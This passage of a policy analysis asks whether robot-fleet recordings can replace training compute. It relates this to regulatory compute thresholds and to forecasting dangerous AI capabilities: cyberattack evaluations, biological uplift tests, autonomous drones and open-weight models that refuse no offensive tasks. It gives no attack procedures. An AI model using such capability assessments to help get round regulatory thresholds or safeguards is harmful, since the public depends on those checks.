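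| 512 | 88 trillion | 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 23,040 | 4,000 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

At the highest rate, the run uses nearly half of Grok 4's compute. But the robots do the same work in all three rows, and most of the extra compute goes to processing repeated images of the same shelf. A company could therefore claim to have frontier-scale data just by changing how it converts video into tokens.

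### How the answer changes with the share that is new

The answer depends on how much of the fleet's data a model could not have predicted from the rest. If that share is 1 per cent, only 0.88 trillion of the fleet's 88 trillion tokens count. One training pass over those tokens would take 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for π0.5.

The table shows other shares. In its last column, the model grows with the data, at about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for text. The right ratio for robots is probably different.

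| Share that is new (illustrative) | New hours per robot per year | New tokens | Compute, 10 billion parameters | Compute, model sized to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.09 trillion | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| 1% | 48 | 0.88 trillion | 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10²³ |
| 10% | 480 | 8.8 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 4,800 | 88 trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

If the model grows with the data, a fleet whose recordings are 1 per cent new supports a training run far smaller than GPT-4's. If 10 per cent are new, the run is about the same size as GPT-4's, and if all are new, it is several times larger than Grok 4's.

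To justify a run as large as Grok 4's, the company would need about 41 trillion new tokens, or 46 per cent of everything its robots recorded. If only 1 per cent were new, it would need about 460,000 robots instead of 10,000, and each added robot would have to record as much new data as the first. The company would also have to pay for a frontier-sized training run, so the data would not replace any compute.

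Making four passes over the data, the number found useful for text, would multiply the compute in the table by four. Raising the share of data that is new from 1 to 10 per cent would increase it much more.

Nobody seems to have measured the share for a real fleet, but there are some clues. 1X's earlier humanoids stopped learning after roughly 20 to 40 hours of repetitive work. If each of the 10,000 robots had its own job of this kind, the useful hours would be 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of its 4,800. Robots that did the same job in similar buildings would contribute less, because their useful hours would overlap. *Cortex 2.0* used 2 per cent of its developers' warehouse interactions for training, though the selection may have left out some useful ones.

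Web data seem to be richer. Vedder describes cleaning that kept about 12 per cent of a large web crawl. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) started with 7.8 billion images and kept 767 million, or 10 per cent, after removing duplicates and poor pictures. These filters test for quality as well as novelty, so the percentages are only loosely comparable. A share near 1 per cent is plausible for routine warehouse work, while 10 per cent would need something more like a home where the robot kept encountering new situations throughout a month of 16-hour days.

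Finding the new part also takes compute. Suppose the company runs a 1-billion-parameter model over every token to decide what to keep. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times as much as training the 10-billion-parameter model on the 1 per cent that remains. Labelling is also slow. Xiaomi's developers needed about two weeks to describe over 100,000 hours of recordings with a 27-billion-parameter model. At the same pace, 48 million hours would take 18 years, so the company would have to use far more chips, a method that needs less compute, or a much smaller selection.

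### Why much of the data would never reach a model

The example assumes the company records every working hour, which is unusual. Goldberg says industry saves little of the data its robots produce, partly because jobs such as welding car bodies hardly vary. As Beard pointed out, most industrial robots only replay fixed programs, so saving their logs would add very little.

Even robots that do record may run for fewer hours than planned. Goldberg reports that Ambi's parcel sorters collected 22 years of data in four years. Ambi had more than 80 machines by the end. If the fleet grew steadily from nothing, it averaged about 40 machines, and each recorded roughly 1,200 hours a year, a quarter of the 4,800 hours in the example.

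Customers may also object to their recordings being used for training, because a factory robot films the products, the process and the staff, and a home robot films the family. A manufacturer could reasonably let its robot supplier use the recordings to repair the manufacturer's robots, but not to train a model that competitors will rent. Paxton expects pooling everyone's data in one place to be the biggest issue. A company that owns the robots and sells a service has a better chance of keeping the data than one that sells the robots outright, but it still needs its customers' consent.

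Moving the video is expensive, but not prohibitively so. If each robot has three cameras that each produce 2 gigabytes of compressed video an hour, again as an illustration, the fleet records 288 petabytes a year. One robot could upload its video over an ordinary broadband connection, at about 9 megabits a second around the clock. A warehouse with 500 robots would need 4.4 gigabits a second. Most operators would probably select recordings on site, as Tesla's cars do, which risks deleting something that a later model could have used.

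Robot recordings are awkward to train on. Cameras, joints and grippers report at different rates, and developers have to line them up in time, which West, in *The data layer tax for robot learning*, calls a common source of subtle bugs. Video often makes up at least 90 per cent of a robot dataset. Most video formats save space by storing a complete image only now and then and recording the changes in between, so software that needs one frame from the middle has to decode earlier ones first, which can leave expensive chips idle. West's company, Rerun, sells tools for this problem and has an interest in making it sound serious, but pooling data from several kinds of robot does take extra work. Xiaomi's developers had to define every gripper's orientation in the same way, mask the joints that some robots lacked and cut stretches in which nothing moved.

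These losses multiply. If the company records half of its robots' working hours, customers allow it to use half of those recordings, and four-fifths of what remains is in a usable format, the 48 million hours fall to 9.6 million. If 1 per cent of those hours are new, the fleet supplies 96,000 new hours a year, enough for about 10²² FLOP of training in one pass. Xiaomi collected slightly more than 96,000 hours, though not all of them new, by giving people handheld grippers.

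## What this implies for forecasting dangerous capabilities

The training run in the last example would use about a thousandth of the compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model may pose a risk to society. If operational data could replace compute, a fleet owner might build a dangerous model using far too little compute to draw regulators' attention. The evidence makes this unlikely for cyberattack and AI research, which depend on reasoning and programming, but it is a real possibility for some physical abilities. Forecasters therefore need to assess each capability separately.

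### How regulators and forecasters use compute

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. It may argue that the model is not dangerous, but unless the Commission agrees, it must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

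California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. New York's law also defines a class of large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

Forecasters use compute in much the same way. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe practical advantages in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can help check the figure without seeing how the model works. Large runs are also expensive, so a threshold mostly affects developers who can afford to comply.

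Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommended raising the European one to 10²⁶ FLOP. Even that may already be too low, since Epoch AI expects about 30 models above it by the start of 2027. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to any change.

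The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but it relies heavily on what they declare. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter asking the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results.

### What a compute count misses

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so models trained just below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year. Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, makes it hard to say how much of the compute used to train the teacher and produce its answers should count toward the student.

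Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a particular skill with a modest amount of compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model after the main training run, to improve the model's reasoning. They also point out that compute predicts average performance across many tasks much better than performance on any single task. This is a serious limitation because forecasters usually want to know about a particular ability, such as breaking into a hardened browser.

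A user can also run a model with more compute. In one security test, OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra use up to 64 helper agents, and it succeeded after 29 hours. The model's training compute doesn't include any of this, and Erben and colleagues would leave such use out of thresholds for developers.

### Whether operational data belong on the list

Erben and colleagues accept that better data can raise capability at a given level of compute, and they would adjust the threshold to reflect this. Operational data therefore belong on the list in principle. But a better training algorithm usually helps with many tasks, while a recording helps mainly with tasks that resemble it. A forecaster could allow for this by writing, for a particular ability d,

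effective compute = C × a × k_d

where C is training compute, a is the efficiency of the developer's algorithms compared with its rivals' and k_d is the compute multiplier that its data provide for that ability. A warehouse fleet could have a k of 50 for packing boxes and 1 for finding software flaws.

The multiplier also converts into time. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, data with a multiplier of k are worth

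12 × ln k / ln 5

months of progress.

| Multiplier for the ability in question | Months gained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.27 | 2 |
| 2.42 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 34 |

The values 1.27 and 2.42 are the lowest and highest average gains reported earlier for careful selection of web text. If a fleet's recordings improved programming as much as the best of that selection, its owner would gain about seven months, assuming rivals had nothing comparable. But nobody has measured such a gain, and robot training left the general scores of Tang and colleagues' model almost unchanged. Until someone finds a gain, a forecaster should use a multiplier close to 1 for programming and mathematics.

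Operational data would make a poor legal threshold even if it mattered. An inspector can count robots and perhaps hours of recording, but even the company that owns the data has difficulty measuring what share of it is new to a model.

### Cyberattack

OpenAI rates its models' most dangerous abilities as High or, above that, Critical. GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach Critical for cyberattack. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal.

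OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in. They supervised it only for safety and to validate the results. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so Astra's performance against the best defences seems to depend on the target and the set-up.

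OpenAI has not said which part of the training produced this jump. The best clue is its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), which reports that internal tests found large gains in cyberattack and agentic coding together. The two skills overlap a great deal, since both require a model to read unfamiliar code, run it and work out why it fails. Memory of old flaws explains some of Astra's scores, but Astra also did much better than its predecessor on flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

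Cyberattacks, like other programming tasks, suit reinforcement learning because software can check most of the results. In one of OpenAI's tests, for example, a model has to retrieve a secret code from the target machine.

Recordings from a packing line contain nothing of this kind. A robot maker's engineers may know how factory networks are laid out, and OpenAI lists the disruption of industrial control systems among its worst cases. But the maker could learn those layouts from manuals and network diagrams, without a fleet of robots.

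The episode also shows the limits of counting compute. Anyone who knew the size of the training run could have guessed that Astra would be unusually capable, but OpenAI had to test the model to discover that it might have crossed the Critical threshold. The company announced this finding the next day.

### AI research

Astra did not reach OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. But it scored 78 per cent on a test built from real faults in OpenAI's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip. OpenAI cautions that this second task is far from designing and carrying out a frontier training run.

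These skills come from code, mathematics and experience with training models. Compute also matters after the model is finished, because most research ideas have to be tested by training a model. A company with a very good research model but few chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. Robots could help to build or maintain data centres, but their recordings would not help the company test those ideas any faster.

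### Biological knowledge and laboratory work

OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological and chemical weapons, meaning it might give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. The company thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge needed to work out why an experiment failed, so it tests whether models can answer questions about such failures. On one set of questions written by virologists, Astra scored 56 per cent, whereas a score of about 31 per cent would place a human expert near the top fifth. But Astra did worse than good human experts at correcting errors in published procedures.

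A model can evidently learn a lot of this practical knowledge without working in a laboratory. But its written answers do not show whether it can guide a person through laboratory work, and OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change the model's rating.

A Critical rating would mean that a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a person. Astra reached none of OpenAI's four indicative thresholds for this. In a test of predicting how well variants of a harmless virus shell would assemble, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. Where OpenAI gives both models' scores for the other thresholds, Astra made only modest progress. The advance that greatly improved its cyber ability improved its ability to predict biological experiments much less.

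Experimental data may be part of the reason. In the virus-shell test, the model received 5,000 laboratory measurements to learn from, and an automated laboratory could produce many more. A fleet of robots might supply data that the web lacks, although the useful part would be the experimental results rather than the robots' movements. Better programming can help too. The nonprofit SecureBio asked models to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, and a version of Astra without safety refusals reached 83 per cent of the published performance, up from 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

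Laboratory automation is one of the bottlenecks OpenAI watches as models approach its Critical threshold. A fleet of laboratory robots therefore deserves much closer attention than a far larger fleet of warehouse robots.

### Weapons and automated production

Reliability can determine whether a robot's physical capability is dangerous at all, whereas in work such as packing parcels it is mostly a commercial matter. If a robot completes each step of a 100-step laboratory procedure 99 per cent of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to 90 per cent. An agent attacking a computer can often retry a failed step in seconds, but a robot that spills a sample may have to start again.

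Even if fleet data only make a system more reliable at familiar work, they could remove the need for skilled people in a dangerous process. Similarly, the owner of a weapons factory would need only machines that keep working with few staff, not a model that can do science.

Autonomous weapons need even less general ability. A drone has to fly, avoid obstacles and recognise things in bad light. Small models can probably do much of this, since the largest model in Waymo's scaling study had only 118 million parameters. Operational data could be particularly valuable here because smoke, damaged cameras and jammed signals are rare in ordinary video. An army that already flies many drones would collect recordings of these conditions, including the failures, whereas a parcel company would not, however many robots it owned.

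Compute thresholds would miss most of these systems. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 160 times less than the European threshold for systemic risk. The criteria in the European Commission's guideline for recognising a general-purpose model are more than 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video, so a model that outputs only movements would normally fall outside it.

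General models are getting better at the knowledge side of production. In one Epoch AI test, models reason about photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. Recognising the next step is still much easier than fitting the parts together, and recordings from the factory where the work is done are most likely to help with the fitting.

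### Starting from an open-weight model

A fleet owner can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and retrain it on its own recordings instead of training a general model itself. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model at cyberattacks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

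Two government bodies had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment.

| Who measured | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
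| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, best open models, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 |

AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for models released in 2025. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so Epoch AI's later estimate does not necessarily mean the gap has widened again. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

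If open models remain 6 to 7 months behind closed ones, an open model will match Astra's cyber ability in March or April 2027. Anyone with enough chips to run it will then have that ability, whether or not they own robots. Running such a model need not cost much. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for a closed model of similar ability.

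Open models also have weaker protections. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and ban some of them, but nobody can do this to people running a downloaded copy.

Retraining an open model would bring few new duties in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a fleet owner takes a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token, and trains it on the 0.88 trillion new tokens from the earlier example. The retraining would use 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of the limit. In California, by contrast, both the original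 run and later modifications count toward the 10²⁶ threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Robot training tends to erode a model's other skills, so the retrained model may well be worse at cyberattacks than the one the company downloaded, but the company still has the original.

### Three actors under three views

The debate over robot data matters most to forecasts about actors with many robots but few chips, or the reverse. The table shows what a forecaster should expect of three such actors under each view.

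| Actor | Deployment builds general ability | Large-scale training builds it | Data and compute are complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with much compute and few robots | Fleet owners catch up with it | It leads in software and soon in robotics | It leads in software but needs data for reliable physical work |
| Manufacturer with a large fleet and modest compute | It approaches the frontier in every field | It stays about as far behind as open models | It has the same software lag but leads in its own kind of physical work |
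| State with much industry and restricted chips | Chip controls lose most of their force | Its lag depends mainly on chips | It trails in software but could lead in automated production |

#### The laboratory

OpenAI is the closest example of the laboratory, and it reached Critical in cyber without a fleet of robots. So whichever view is correct, forecasts of a frontier laboratory's cyber ability should not assume that it needs robots first.

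The views differ more about physical danger. If large-scale training is enough, customers could make robots useful for harmful work by connecting them to one of the laboratory's next few models. The laboratory's refusals and monitoring would then have to cover robots as well as text. If data and compute are complements, a forecaster should watch the laboratory's partners. Customers who steer robots with a rented model send it images from their workplaces, so the laboratory could gather operational data without owning the robots, if its contracts allow it.

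#### The manufacturer

A forecast of the manufacturer's capabilities in cyberattack, AI research and most biological knowledge should start from the best open model it can run. Its robot fleet changes that forecast only if deploying robots builds the models' general ability. In that case, the manufacturer's models would get better at programming as its robots took on more varied work, and the manufacturer would catch up to the frontier faster than a software company with the same chips.

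On the complement view, the manufacturer poses the most concern in its own field. A company that runs laboratory robots could automate dangerous procedures before any frontier AI laboratory could, while a parcel-handling company would mainly improve at handling parcels. If large-scale training is enough, even in its own field the manufacturer's advantage lasts only until general models can do the same work reliably.

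#### The state

China is the obvious example of such a state, because it has a vast robot industry and the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. But its developers are only months behind the frontier. By the earlier formula, an actor with a fifth of the frontier's compute would be a year behind if compute were all that mattered. An actor that is less far behind may have better algorithms or be learning from other developers' models, so a forecaster should not attribute the smaller gap to its robots without evidence.

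Unlike a manufacturer, a state can concentrate scarce chips on one training run, require factories to share recordings in a common format, and combine a nearly up-to-date general model with its own machines. If data and compute are complements, a state that does all three is in the strongest position for automated production and perhaps for autonomous weapons, even if its models are half a year old.

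If deployment builds general ability, a forecaster would have to track how many learning robots the state has at work as closely as its chip supply. If general ability comes from large-scale training instead, new robots should hardly change the forecast of the state's cyberattack capability. Robots could eventually help the state build chip factories, which would give it more compute, but that would take years.

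### Signs that should change a forecast

| Sign | What to change |
|---|---|
| A model trained partly on robot recordings beats an identical model given other new data at programming or science | Bring forward cyber and research forecasts for fleet owners |
| A fleet owner buys or rents enough chips for a frontier training run | Bring forward every forecast for that company |
| The open-weight lag in cyber falls below three months | Bring forward cyber forecasts for everyone without a frontier model of their own |
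| Robots complete long laboratory procedures unattended, with unfamiliar materials | Bring forward forecasts for biological weapons, even if compute has not changed |
| A fleet's twelfth month of recordings helps with unfamiliar jobs as much as its first | Bring forward physical forecasts for its owner |
| A state trains one model on recordings from many manufacturers | Bring forward physical forecasts for that state |
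| General models reach factory reliability without data from the site | Give fleets less weight in every forecast |

The comparison between identical models would be the most informative, but companies may not publish one. Outsiders could instead look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, which Erben and colleagues suggest should trigger an investigation. An investigator should first check whether the developer started from an open model, distilled a closed one or misreported its compute. Robot data would be a plausible explanation only after ruling these out.

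Announcements of robots shipped, hours recorded or tokens collected should change a forecast very little, because a company can double all three by doing more of the same work. Videos of a robot doing something impressive once are also weak evidence, because the dangerous physical processes discussed here require a robot to succeed many times in a row.

### Errors from counting one input

A forecaster who counts only training compute will overlook actors who download a capable model or spend heavily on running one, and can easily miss small, specialised physical systems. A weapons developer with a good stock of drone recordings, or a company that automates laboratories, might never train a model with more than 10²³ FLOP. Lowering the legal threshold far enough to catch them would also cover many harmless models, so regulators would do better to look at what such systems do and where they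 work.

Training compute can also seem to predict the largest models' capabilities more precisely than it does. Two models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP may differ greatly in their ability to carry out cyberattacks if one developer did much more reinforcement learning on code.

Counting only robots leads to worse mistakes about software. It would have ranked Amazon and Tesla far ahead of OpenAI in 2026, even though OpenAI's model was the one that broke into the hardened browser. It would also treat each of China's two million industrial robots as a source of training data, when most of them probably replay fixed programs. A government that relied on such a count could inspect warehouses and miss the next Critical model being trained in a data centre.
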